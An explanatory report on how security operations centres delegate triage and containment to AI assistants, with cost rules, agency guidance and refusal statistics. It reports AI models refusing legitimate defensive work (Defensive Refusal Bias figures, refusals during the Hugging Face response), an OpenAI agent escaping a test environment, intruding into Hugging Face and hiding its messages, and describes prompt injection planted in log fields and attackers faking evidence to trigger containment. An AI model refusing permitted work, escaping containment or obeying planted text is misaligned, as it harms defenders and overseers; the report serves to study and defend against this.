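# Delegating security decisions to AI assistants: choosing a model and supervising it

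## What security teams hand over to AI assistants

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts for attacks and responds to them. Its daily work starts with alerts, which detection tools send when an event matches a suspicious pattern. Most alerts have a harmless cause, but until recently a person had to open each one to find that out. SOCs now give part of this work to AI assistants, mostly systems built on large language models. "Assistant" here means any AI system that a team uses for security work. An agent is an assistant that acts through tools, for example by searching the logs or, if it has permission, locking an account.

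Suppose an organisation's detection tools raise 2,000 alerts a day, of which 10 come from real attacks. Its SOC employs ten full-time staff, the size of a baseline SOC according to SANS (2025), a training and research institute for security staff. Ten people on 40-hour weeks supply about 57 hours of attention a day, averaged over the week. If they did nothing but read alerts, they would have less than two minutes for each. The assumed 2,000 alerts a day is not excessive, since *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) puts the load on enterprises at upwards of 3,000 and adds that many organisations leave nearly half of theirs uninvestigated.

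### One alert, from detection to containment

One of the 2,000 starts at two in the morning, when a laptop in the invented organisation's accounts department connects to an internet address that a detection rule treats as suspicious. The rule may run in endpoint security software on the laptop or in the SIEM (security information and event management system), a central store that collects logs from across the organisation and checks them against rules. Either way, a ticket appears in the SOC's queue.

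The next step is triage, in which an analyst decides whether to close the alert or pass it on for investigation. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe this step in detail in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, drawing on a fourteen-month study of a university's SOC in which two of them worked shifts as analysts. The analyst checks the outside address against threat-intelligence services, which keep records of known malicious addresses. She searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it around the time of the alert. The SIEM returns only a network address, and the network assigns addresses to connected devices temporarily, so she checks the lease records for the device that held it at that moment. She then looks up the owner's name in a device register. Each query depends on the previous answer, each system has its own login and query language, and analysts spend much of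 a shift copying values from one browser tab to another. Deciding whether the alert indicates an intrusion or a harmless event that triggered a rule takes a small fraction of the time.

If the address belongs to a known malware operator, the analyst passes the alert to a more experienced colleague to investigate. The colleague checks which program opened the connection, whether the attacker has obtained a password, and whether other machines have contacted the same address. Many SOCs divide their staff by these steps, with tier 1 analysts doing triage, tier 2 investigating, and tier 3 hunting for attackers who haven't set off an alert.

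The last step is containment, which means limiting the attack. Here the SOC cuts the laptop off from the network and disables its owner's account. Cleaning the machine, restoring it and writing the incident report come later.

### Four degrees of delegation

An assistant can help at any of these steps, and it can do more or less of the work at each. The table lists the possibilities for the laptop alert.

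| Step | Assistant summarises | Assistant recommends | Assistant acts after approval | Assistant acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Explains in plain words why the rule fired | Proposes a change to a rule that fires too often | Installs the new rule once an engineer agrees | Raises alerts of its own from the raw logs |
| Triage | Puts the results of the lookups into one short report | Suggests closing the alert or passing it on | Closes the ticket when the analyst confirms | Closes tickets or passes them on with nobody looking |
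| Investigation | Arranges the events on a timeline | Suggests the next search | Runs each search that the analyst approves | Chooses and runs searches until it can name a cause |
| Containment | Lists the affected machines and accounts | Proposes isolating the laptop | Isolates the laptop when the analyst agrees | Isolates the laptop at once and reports afterwards |

Summarising needs only a model that reads and writes text. *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (Vinay, 2025), a survey by a Microsoft researcher, treats these text-only models as the first generation of AI systems in the field. They cannot query a log or look up an address, and the analyst has to supply any earlier information again with each new question. When a fact is missing, the model may invent a plausible one.

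Agents partly fix this by working in a loop in which the model reasons about what it still needs to know, calls a tool, reads the result and revises its plan. Their claims can then rest on real logs, but an early error can affect later steps. As Vinay points out, a wrong first hypothesis produces a poor query, and the results then reinforce the hypothesis. Later designs let an agent call only functions that engineers have defined in advance. This prevents arbitrary commands, though an agent can still choose the wrong permitted search or misread the results.

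Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, use a similar five-level scale, from fully manual to fully autonomous. They criticize many earlier schemes for treating autonomy as fixed, or as either on or off. They prefer to vary the level by task, according to the task's complexity, the importance of the systems it touches and the trust the assistant has earned. On this view, it makes sense to decide on delegation separately for each cell of the table, and a SOC might well let an assistant run its own searches but only propose containment.

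There are also intermediate arrangements between acting after approval and acting alone. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a research prototype, an agent may carry out reversible containment once another AI component, the critic, has validated the action, whereas an irreversible change to the network always waits for a human operator. The Australian government, in its guidance *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), likewise wants organisations to limit autonomous actions to ones that are narrow, reversible and approved in advance. For uncertain cases it has the AI propose containment and a human responder review the proposal. (Approval only counts as a separate degree while somebody is really reading the requests.)

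### Misses and false alarms

An assistant that sorts alerts can go wrong in two ways. In a miss, it closes a real attack as harmless. For example, it might see a login from abroad, note that the employee travels a lot, and close the alert, when a thief has used her password. In a false alarm, it passes on or acts on a harmless event as though it were an attack. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 25 SOC practitioners, a SOC manager described a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look just like data theft to anyone who does not know the backup schedule.

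The miss rate is the share of real attacks that the assistant wrongly closes. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of harmless alerts labelled "malicious". The two rates have very different denominators, which matters a lot when attacks are rare. If the invented organisation's assistant has a miss rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 5%, each day it closes one real attack and passes on nine, along with about 100 of the 1,990 harmless alerts. About one in twelve of the alerts it passes on is therefore a real attack. Overall accuracy is almost useless here, because an assistant that closed all 2,000 alerts unread would be right 99.5% of the time and miss every attack.

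The invented organisation's share of real attacks, 0.5% of alerts, is if anything too high. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, 2,000 alerts a day would contain one real attack every five days, and the same assistant would pass on more than 500 harmless alerts for each attack it caught. This is one SOC, and what counts as an alert differs between tools, so another organisation's figure could be quite far from either.

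The harm from a false alarm depends on how much the SOC has delegated. An analyst loses a few minutes if the assistant only recommends actions, but if it contains attacks on its own, the same error cuts an innocent employee off from her work or stops the backups.

### Where the model runs and what it may touch

An organisation can use a hosted model or run one itself. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and the SOC reaches it over the internet. An analyst who pastes a firewall log into ChatGPT, for example, is sending that log outside the organisation. A self-run model runs on machines that the organisation controls. Banstola and colleagues ran their assistant on a single NVIDIA computer inside a university's SOC, so that hostnames and the names of staff and students stayed on the university's network.

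An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so that others can run it. For example, a SOC could install one of Meta's Llama models on its own server to read malware reports. People tend to confuse "open-weight" with "self-run", which describes where a model runs. A provider can also host an open-weight model and sell access to it. Some companies rent a dedicated environment from a cloud provider, which Thurner and colleagues count separately as a private cloud.

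Administrative privileges are permission to change systems, accounts or security settings. An assistant with read access can see that an accounts clerk logged in at two in the morning, but it needs administrative privileges to disable her account. Banstola and colleagues reason that because all the university assistant's tools were read-only, a failed run wastes an investigation but leaves the systems unchanged. They are right about changes to systems, but a misleading report could still persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack, even if the assistant has no administrative privileges.

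An attacker can cause such a report deliberately through prompt injection, which means planting text in the data an assistant reads so that the assistant follows the attacker's instructions. Logs are full of text that outsiders choose. For instance, a browser sends its own name when it contacts a web server, and an attacker can replace that name with a sentence saying that this is an authorised test and that the alert should be closed. A person would dismiss the sentence, but a model may take it for an instruction. The Australian guidance therefore calls for safeguards wherever logs flow into an AI system. The possible damage depends on the assistant's privileges. Planted text might get a read-only assistant to report an attack as harmless, while an assistant with administrative privileges might switch off the security software.

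### How far organisations delegate in 2026

Most SOCs use AI tools, but far fewer have defined how to use them. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of 444 practitioners use AI or machine-learning tools. For 36%, these tools are a defined part of SOC operations, while the other 43% use them outside any defined workflow. The survey question covered both language models and older machine-learning detectors, so these figures probably overstate how many SOCs have an assistant in the sense used here.

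Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, measures the degree of delegation more directly. Of his 536 respondents, 78% actively use AI in their security strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. Among these users, 21% are still experimenting, 33% have deployed AI without depending on it, and 7% describe the deployment as fully autonomous, with very little oversight. That 7% is between 5% and 6% of all respondents, and we can't tell from the label which decisions the AI makes. Bromiley also asked where people had confidence in AI decisions that no human had reviewed. For alert triage and for incident response, 37% had confidence in them, but only 30% did for confirming that a threat is real. The triage and confirmation figures are hard to reconcile, because triage largely consists of judging whether a threat is real.

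Vendors sponsor both surveys, and every organisation in Bromiley's sample already uses AI or plans to, so his figures are probably higher than those for the field as a whole. SOC practitioners at 17 organisations were more cautious when Thurner and colleagues interviewed them. They valued language models for writing reports and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," said one, who tests defences by attacking them. The analysts disagreed about automated response. One thought it too risky, while another thought delay was the greater risk, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. One company with more than 150,000 employees has already automated part of its response, including the triage of "impossible traveller" alerts, where one account logs in from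 two places too far apart to travel between in the time. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so the earlier ones concern models well behind today's. Some of the complaints about technical depth are therefore out of date, but the complaint that models lack knowledge of the particular organisation may still hold, since many practitioners blamed that gap on their own scattered data.

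In the last four months of the university study, experienced analysts could hand a ticket to the assistant, which did the lookups, took screenshots of the results and drafted the report. The analysts still decided whether to close it. In more than 90% of cases they reused the assistant's output in the closing report, and Banstola and colleagues estimate that the heaviest users saved 30 to 50% of their time per ticket, based on the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes. Use was voluntary, and the people who built the assistant were on hand throughout. The reuse rate shows that analysts found the drafts good enough to sign, but it doesn't measure how many of the closed tickets were really harmless.

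On the available evidence, SOCs mostly hand over reading, searching and writing, and a minority hand over closing alerts or containing attacks. The head of the invented organisation's SOC could stop there or go further. Either way, they need to settle which decisions the assistant may take, which model it should run on (a provider's or one in-house), and what supervision will catch its mistakes with ten people and 2,000 alerts a day.

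## Deciding which decisions to delegate

Before letting an assistant act on its own, the head of the SOC needs to know how much damage a mistake would do and what the organisation loses while the assistant waits for a person. Both depend mostly on the organisation's systems and staffing, so she can work them out before choosing a model.

### Listing and rating the decisions

She starts by listing the decisions the SOC makes. "Containment" is too broad an entry because it covers both isolating a clerk's laptop and isolating the server that checks everybody's password. Both may take the same click in the security software, but isolating the server would stop the whole company rather than inconvenience one clerk, so the two decisions need separate lines.

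She then rates each decision on four points. The first is how much the organisation loses if the assistant acts on a harmless event. The people who run the affected system usually know this better than the SOC does. The second is how much extra damage a real attack does between the moment the assistant could have acted and the moment a person would have. This depends on staffing, so waiting for a person to disconnect the same laptop allows more damage at two in the morning than at noon.

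The third consideration is whether the action can be reversed. A technician can reconnect a laptop in minutes, but nobody can recover the data on a wiped disk that had no backup. Someone also has to notice the mistake and still be able to undo it, which may be impossible if the assistant has just disabled the administrator's account. The last consideration is whether an attacker can provoke the action by faking evidence that seems to justify it.

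### When to act without waiting

Rough figures for the first two ratings are enough to give a rule. Let p be the assistant's estimate of the probability that the attack is real, W the loss from acting wrongly, and D the extra loss from waiting when the attack is real. The avoidable losses are then as follows.

| | Real attack (probability p) | Harmless event (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | W |
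| Wait for a person | D | 0 |

If the attack is real, the laptop has to come off the network sooner or later, so that cost appears in both rows and drops out. Acting at once has an expected loss of (1 − p) × W, and waiting has an expected loss of p × D. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × W is less than p × D, which rearranges to:

**p > W / (W + D)**

In the invented organisation, isolating the accounts laptop by mistake costs $200, for a clerk's lost morning and a technician's visit. Waiting for the on-call analyst during a real attack costs $20,000 on average, because the intruder may reach other machines. Isolating the laptop therefore costs less on average than waiting when p, the probability of a real attack, is above a threshold of 200/20,200, or about 1%. At p = 5%, isolating it costs $190 on average and waiting costs $1,000.

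Isolating the central login server by mistake costs $500,000, since nobody can work until it returns, and waiting during a real attack costs $300,000. The threshold for isolating it is 500,000/800,000, or 62.5%. Even at p = 50%, isolating the server costs $250,000 on average and waiting costs $150,000, so the assistant should wake somebody up.

A threshold of 1% still rules out isolation in many cases. Only 0.5% of the invented organisation's raw alerts are real attacks, so isolating a laptop on every alert would lose money. After triage, about one in twelve is real, which is well above the threshold, so isolation is worthwhile. But in a SOC where only 0.01% of alerts are real, about 0.2% of the alerts the same assistant passed on would be attacks, and isolating laptops on that evidence alone would lose money. Two organisations with identical laptops and assistants can therefore need opposite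 settings.

The rule also covers only one alert at a time. If all the alerts that the invented assistant passes on concerned laptops, isolating every one would save about $180,000 a day and cost about $20,000 in mistakes. Those mistakes would cut off about a hundred innocent employees every day. The help desk would soon fall behind, and W would rise above $200.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses the same formula to decide whether to escalate an alert or close it. It assumes that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9.09%. The paper tests this on a public set of labelled network traffic, using two conventional machine-learning classifiers. With one of them, the usual cut-off of 50% missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms. Correcting the classifier's probabilities, lowering the threshold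 and escalating uncertain cases cut the misses to 77, while false alarms rose to 18,007. The comparison changes several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the lower threshold, and it uses fixed cut-offs in place of analysts. The test set also contains tens of thousands of attacks, unlike a queue with ten a day. Still, the result shows how badly a cut-off of 50% can perform when one kind of error is far worse than the other.

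### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that p is well calibrated, meaning that of all the alerts given a 10% probability, about one in ten is a real attack. The SOC has to test whether a language model's stated confidence meets that standard. Errors matter less when p is far from the threshold. If the assistant reports 5% for the laptop and the true probability is 2%, isolation is still the right decision. But if it reports 80% for the login server and the true probability is 50%, the error changes the decision.

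It also assumes that the person decides correctly and at no cost, which is optimistic. Suppose the analyst would approve one in five needless isolations of the login server. Waiting then avoids only 80% of W, and the threshold falls from 62.5% to 57%. It falls further if she sometimes dismisses a real attack or if her time is expensive. Human error is therefore a reason to delegate more, unless it also makes the estimate of p unreliable.

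Closing an alert needs a different comparison, because a wrong closure misses an attack, while waiting mostly takes an analyst's time. If reading an alert costs $5 and a missed attack costs $20,000, letting the assistant close alerts alone saves money only if fewer than one in 4,000 of the alerts it closes is an attack. The assistant in the running example closes about 1,900 alerts a day, including one real attack, so letting it close them all would lose money. But the ten analysts don't have time to read all 1,900 properly, so the SOC has to divide the alerts by type and let the assistant close those with a long record of harmless causes.

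### When an attacker supplies the evidence

An attacker who understands the rule can turn it against the organisation. Suppose an intruder controls a forgotten test computer but can't get into the login server, which the assistant may isolate whenever p exceeds 62.5%. From the test computer, the intruder sends the server a burst of requests typical of a well-known password-stealing tool and makes it look up the web address of a known malware operator. This combination has meant a compromised server nine times out of ten.

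The assistant therefore puts p at 90%. It calculates an expected loss of $50,000 from acting and $270,000 from waiting, so it isolates the server, and nobody in the company can log in. The intruder has caused a $500,000 outage without breaking into the server. The assistant's arithmetic was correct, but the 90% came from events that nobody had staged, so it stopped applying once an attacker had learned the pattern.

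Older defences have the same weakness. If a system locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the username can lock its owner out. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national agencies, warns that carefully constructed inputs can cause misclassifications in critical security contexts. Prompt injection can also push p the other way, so that the assistant closes a real alert.

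The laptop is a less attractive target, since one false isolation costs only $200. An attacker who could trigger 500 of them would do far more damage, so an assistant that isolates laptops without asking needs a limit, say five an hour, after which a person has to approve any more. For the login server, the SOC could require evidence that is harder to fake from outside, such as a record from the server's own security software that a malicious program is running there.

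The SOC can also look for a narrower action. The assistant could block the one machine sending suspicious requests to the login server instead of isolating the server. If a mistaken block costs $2,000 and an immediate block prevents $250,000 of damage in a real attack, the threshold is about 0.8%. In the example, the block would have cut off the intruder's test computer and left everyone else working.

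### What the agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced guidance on using AI agents, issued jointly with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and describe suitable tasks as repetitive and well defined. They add that an organisation should consider whether it could drop a repetitive task, which may carry less risk than automating it.

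The agencies want organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies would require approval for actions such as system resets and the deletion of critical records, and they want any request to delete logs quarantined until someone has reviewed it. They also advise giving each agent only the privileges its task needs.

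The guidance's criteria of impact, likelihood and reversibility cover much of what goes into W, but none of them measures D. This may be because the guidance covers agents of every kind, including ones that approve purchases or answer customers. The omission hardly matters for a purchasing agent, since an invoice can usually wait until morning, but a SOC may lose more by waiting than by acting wrongly, as with the laptop.

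On 24 July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, published a statement on the lessons of an incident involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been testing the models' cyber skills when they escaped the test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. The agency concluded that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, but could also exceed their authority if organisations deployed them carelessly. It advised organisations to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses, widen an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature, and require human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

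This seems less strict than "only low-risk tasks", although the May guidance also recommends increasing autonomy in phases. The agency goes further in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, where it accepts that AI may run several playbooks (response procedures the SOC has written in advance) at machine speed during simultaneous incidents, while people oversee the high-impact decisions. It still wants people to approve destructive or irreversible recovery steps, such as rolling back data.

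### Whether people are too slow

Some security companies argue that this caution is out of date because attacks now finish before a person can respond. The Finnish magazine ETN's *Tietoturva ei enää ehdi odottaa ihmistä* ("Security no longer has time to wait for a human") reports this argument from Hossein Jazi, a researcher at the security company Fortinet. He thinks defenders need autonomous agents that can detect and stop attacks at machine speed, while people set the limits and handle the exceptions. The article adds that automatic countermeasures must not do more harm than the attack, which amounts to the cost rule.

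The Russian technology site iXBT collects many of the relevant figures in *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026) ("The speed of automated attacks is rising"). In 2018, according to the security company CrowdStrike, intruders took an average of 1 hour 58 minutes to move from the first machine they compromised to others. The average is now 29 minutes, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Defenders commonly aim to detect an attack within one minute, investigate it within ten and stop it within sixty. A security operations centre that only just met the last target could stop the attack half an hour after the average intruder had reached other machines. In a campaign against medical organisations in Argentina, an AI agent changed tactics 29 seconds after a defence blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five scrambled passwords from a server that controls logins.

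In the cost rule, faster attacks raise D because they do more damage during the same wait. This strengthens the case for isolating laptops at once, but the effect is weaker for the login server. If faster attacks doubled D to $600,000, the server's threshold would fall from 62.5% to 45%, and if they tripled it, to 36%. The assistant would still need strong evidence, which an attacker could fake.

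Very fast attacks may also leave nothing for the assistant to save. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* describes a case, disclosed by Microsoft on 5 November 2026, in which an AI agent went from searching public code for exposed credentials to extracting secrets from a cloud service in five minutes. The essay stresses that this single case doesn't show how fast such attacks usually are. It argues for access controls that refuse an unauthorised request before anyone identifies the attack, since even a quick response may come too late. An assistant that spends two minutes searching logs is also too slow for an attack that takes 27 seconds, and D for its decision may be close to zero.

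In other cases, the delay is far longer than human speed limits can explain. iXBT also reports a September attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure in which AI agents carried out the later steps. The institute's team detected the intrusion in 19 minutes, but took 19 hours to prepare a first response and another 9 hours to contain the attack. Either an assistant acting alone or an on-call analyst with authority to disconnect the system might have saved most of that time.

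Most of the speed figures come from companies that sell automated defence, and the most striking ones describe the fastest cases. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, has no such commercial interest, and it confirms part of the argument. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September attacks had not yet risen in line with the agencies' warnings about AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late November the NCSC was seeing a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The agency found them fast, cheap and persistent, but also noisy and therefore easy to detect. They exploited familiar weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks autonomous defences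 are still too immature to rely on.

Tests of AI attackers suggest that defenders often have some time after the break-in. The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reports that all ten leading models tested by the security firm Ensign InfoSecurity broke into the test system, but at least half struggled to steal logins and move between systems consistently. Another firm, Horizon3, found that AI models fell for decoys 78.5% of the time, against 37% for human hackers. Both firms sell security services, and newer models may do better. Decoys are still useful for delegation. No employee has a reason to open a fake password file, so an alert that someone has opened one greatly raises p before the assistant searches any logs. The SOC can then have the assistant immediately isolate the laptop that opened the file.

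The speed of attacks is therefore a good reason to let an assistant take small, reversible actions alone. The agencies' advice allows this if "low-risk" describes the action, since wrongly isolating one laptop does little harm even when the attack behind the alert is serious. A SOC that reads the advice as a ban on all automatic containment would give attackers time to do serious damage. The agencies are right to insist that a person decide on large actions, and the better answer to fast attacks there is to have someone on call who can decide quickly.

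### Recommended degrees of delegation

The table applies the four ratings to eight common decisions in the invented organisation. The last column gives an upper limit, and a new assistant should start below it. Some entries would change in an organisation where the same decisions have different consequences. A hospital, for instance, should treat a laptop that controls a scanner more like the login server.

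| Decision | Cost of a wrong action | Cost of delay | Reversible? | Can an attacker provoke it? | Recommended degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs and look up addresses for an alert | A few wasted searches | Slower triage | Nothing to undo | Yes, with little to gain | Acts alone |
| Close an alert of a type with a long harmless record, such as nightly backups | A missed attack, though rarely | Analysts' time | Yes, if someone reopens it in time | Yes, by imitating the harmless event | Acts alone, while analysts check a sample |
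| Close any other alert | A missed attack | Analysts' time | Yes, if someone reopens it in time | Yes | Recommends |
| Isolate one employee's laptop | About $200 | About $20,000 | Yes, within minutes | Yes, so the number needs a cap | Acts alone, up to five an hour |
| Disable an ordinary employee's account | Some hours of one person's work | High if a thief has the password | Yes, within minutes | Yes, easily | Acts alone, up to the same cap |
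| Block an outside internet address | Low for most addresses, high for a supplier's | Moderate | Yes | Yes, by attacking through a shared service | Acts alone for one hour, with suppliers exempt |
| Isolate the central login server | About $500,000 | About $300,000 | The server returns, but the lost work doesn't | Yes, with much to gain | Acts after approval |
| Wipe a computer and restore it from backup | Lost data and evidence | Low once the computer is isolated | No | Yes, to destroy evidence | Acts after approval |

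## Hosted models: refusals, data and dependence on the provider

Every entry in that table assumes that the assistant will carry out its task when an alert arrives. If the assistant runs on a hosted model, this depends partly on the provider, which can block a request or withdraw the model. The provider can also keep a copy of the request. Organisations accept these risks because hosted models have considerable advantages.

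### What a provider offers

The main advantage of hosted models is capability. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert-level hacking puzzles and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%. In three of ten attempts, Mythos Preview also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that takes human experts about 20 hours. These results date from May 2026 and measure attacking rather than triage, but the same skills can help defenders. In one Firefox release, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in an evaluation with Mythos Preview. The lead over open-weight models may be small, though. CNA reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly rivals OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at coding and agentic work and costs less.

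With a hosted model, the organisation also needs no machines of its own, whereas GLM-5.2 needs specialised hardware that someone has to buy or rent and then maintain. The invented organisation's ten analysts could start the same day with an account and an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer in requests to the provider.

Providers also watch for people who misuse their models. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign that used its Claude models. Fortune (2025) reports that during a ten-day investigation the company banned the attackers' accounts as it identified them, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic says it then expanded its detection and built better classifiers (programs that label a request as harmful or harmless). In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes further campaigns that it disrupted,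 and says it shared intelligence about them where appropriate. An organisation might therefore learn from a provider that it has been attacked. But a provider can't see attacks that don't use its own models, so its monitoring doesn't replace a SOC.

### The Hugging Face response

The same safeguards can block defenders, as Hugging Face found in July 2026 after OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset, which ran code on a machine that processes uploads. From there it collected credentials and moved into several internal server clusters over a weekend. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the summary of a later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July.

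Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI assistant, a language model that triages security data, after several signals were correlated. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools produced signals, but the alerts kept too low a priority and nothing correlated them while the attack was running. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late, which would make the detection less of a success for delegated triage. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend made a difference.

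The responders then had to establish a timeline of what the intruder had done, list the credentials it had touched, and tell real damage from decoy activity. At one minute per action, reading 17,600 actions would take a single analyst more than seven working weeks. Many of the messages were also unreadable because the agent had split, encrypted and compressed them. noze reports that a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and that the responders found the rest by reproducing the agent's encryption key.

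Hugging Face first sent this work to leading hosted models. The requests contained large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability), and the providers' safeguards blocked them. The first disclosure named no models. The timeline, published on 27 July, names Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). noze adds that the safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one. Neither account gives the number of refusals, and "a large part" implies that the models did some of the work. Anthropic may not have been the only provider involved, since the first disclosure refers to "providers".

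The team switched to GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), and ran a compressed version on its own machines. The responders used the model to decode most of the hidden messages and build a tool for tracing the agent's actions. Hugging Face says the AI-driven analysis took hours, while such work usually takes days. Neither the attacker data nor the credentials mentioned in it left Hugging Face's systems.

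The figure of hours is the company's own estimate, made without a timed comparison, but it is plausible given the size of the log. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at SANS, writes that the team still couldn't distinguish leftover test code from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. Its business is distributing such models, so it benefits commercially from this advice. Lee reached the same conclusion in a post-mortem he co-wrote, but Hugging Face's response team reviewed it, so it is not fully independent. Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to switch, because it had suitable machines and people who work with open-weight models every day. The invented organisation has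 neither, and its analysts would probably have gone back to reading the log by hand.

### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how common refusals are, using 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams in the competition defend live systems against professional attackers, so all the requests came from legitimate defenders. The paper's definition of a refusal includes a flat "I can't help with that", a deflection, and general advice too vague to act on.

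Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the requests. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%, so an open-weight model can refuse too. Refusal rates varied more by task than by model. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (configuring a system to make it harder to attack), 34.3% of those about malware analysis, 18.9% of those about incident response, and none of those about log analysis.

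These figures are probably too high. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm unable to". In a sample of 200 responses, this method labelled 50% as refusals, while human readers labelled 35%. The sample can't be typical of the full dataset, which had a 12.2% refusal rate, so the ratio between the two percentages can't be used to correct the figures exactly. All three models also date from 2024. The Hugging Face case shows that refusals were still a problem in 2026, but 18.9% isn't a reliable estimate of the rate for a current model.

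Surprisingly, saying "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders in such an exercise) seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers rewrote requests to remove these phrases, the refusal rate for these requests fell to 13.7%. They suggest that a justification marks the request as sensitive, or that models have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them.

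The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. The published rates imply that only about 6% of the requests, or roughly 140, contained an authorisation phrase. The paper also reports no control in which the researchers sent the original wording again, and a model that refuses once may answer the next time. The one rewritten request it prints changes more than the authorisation. A student had asked for a program to try default passwords on every web application in a network, for a competition try-out, to train "our cyber athletes". The new version asked for the same program "to enhance our skills". Even so, nothing in the data suggests that stating one's authorisation helps.

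*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) mentions a partial exception. Models seemed slightly more likely to help when a student described damage that had already happened, but this effect disappeared if the request also contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation.

### Why log analysis passed in one case and failed in the other

Hugging Face was analysing a log, a task the models in the study never refused. The difference comes from how the study sorted its requests. A program searched each request for keywords and put it in the first category that matched, checking for log analysis last. A request to search a log for signs of an "exploit" therefore counted as vulnerability assessment, and one that mentioned a "breach" counted as incident response. Only requests that matched no earlier category counted as log analysis, for example a question about how to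 filter entries in a SIEM.

A request's overall meaning also seems to matter more than its individual words. The researchers trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier given only the presence of attack words and authorisation phrases ranked a refused request above an answered one 57% of the time (guessing would give 50%). One given a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning did so 83% of the time. The models apparently refuse whatever resembles harmful material, and Hugging Face's log contained a lot of such material.

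For the invented organisation, refusals would be rare in routine triage and more common in investigation. A hosted model will probably summarise the firewall records for the accounts laptop. It is more likely to refuse if the analyst then pastes in a scrambled script from the same laptop and asks what it does, because that is a request for malware analysis.

### A whole investigation

An investigation takes many requests, so even a modest refusal rate can stop it. At 18.9% per request, the chance that one request succeeds is 81.1%. If refusals are independent, the chance that ten in a row all succeed is

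**0.811¹⁰ ≈ 0.12**

or 12%. At the malware-analysis rate of 34.3%, it is 1.5%.

But refusals are probably not independent. Campbell and colleagues looked at the ten requests closest in meaning to each request. When a request was refused, 32.7% of these neighbours were also refused, compared with 12.3% when it was answered. Requests in the same investigation resemble one another because they concern the same attack and often include the same log.

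Suppose the model refuses 5% of requests in 70% of incidents, and 51% in the other 30%. The average refusal rate is still about 18.9%, but the chance that ten requests in a row go through without a refusal is now 42%. In the high-refusal group, fewer than one investigation in a thousand gets that far. Clustering therefore makes an uninterrupted investigation more likely overall, but refusals may block most of the work on the incidents where they are concentrated.

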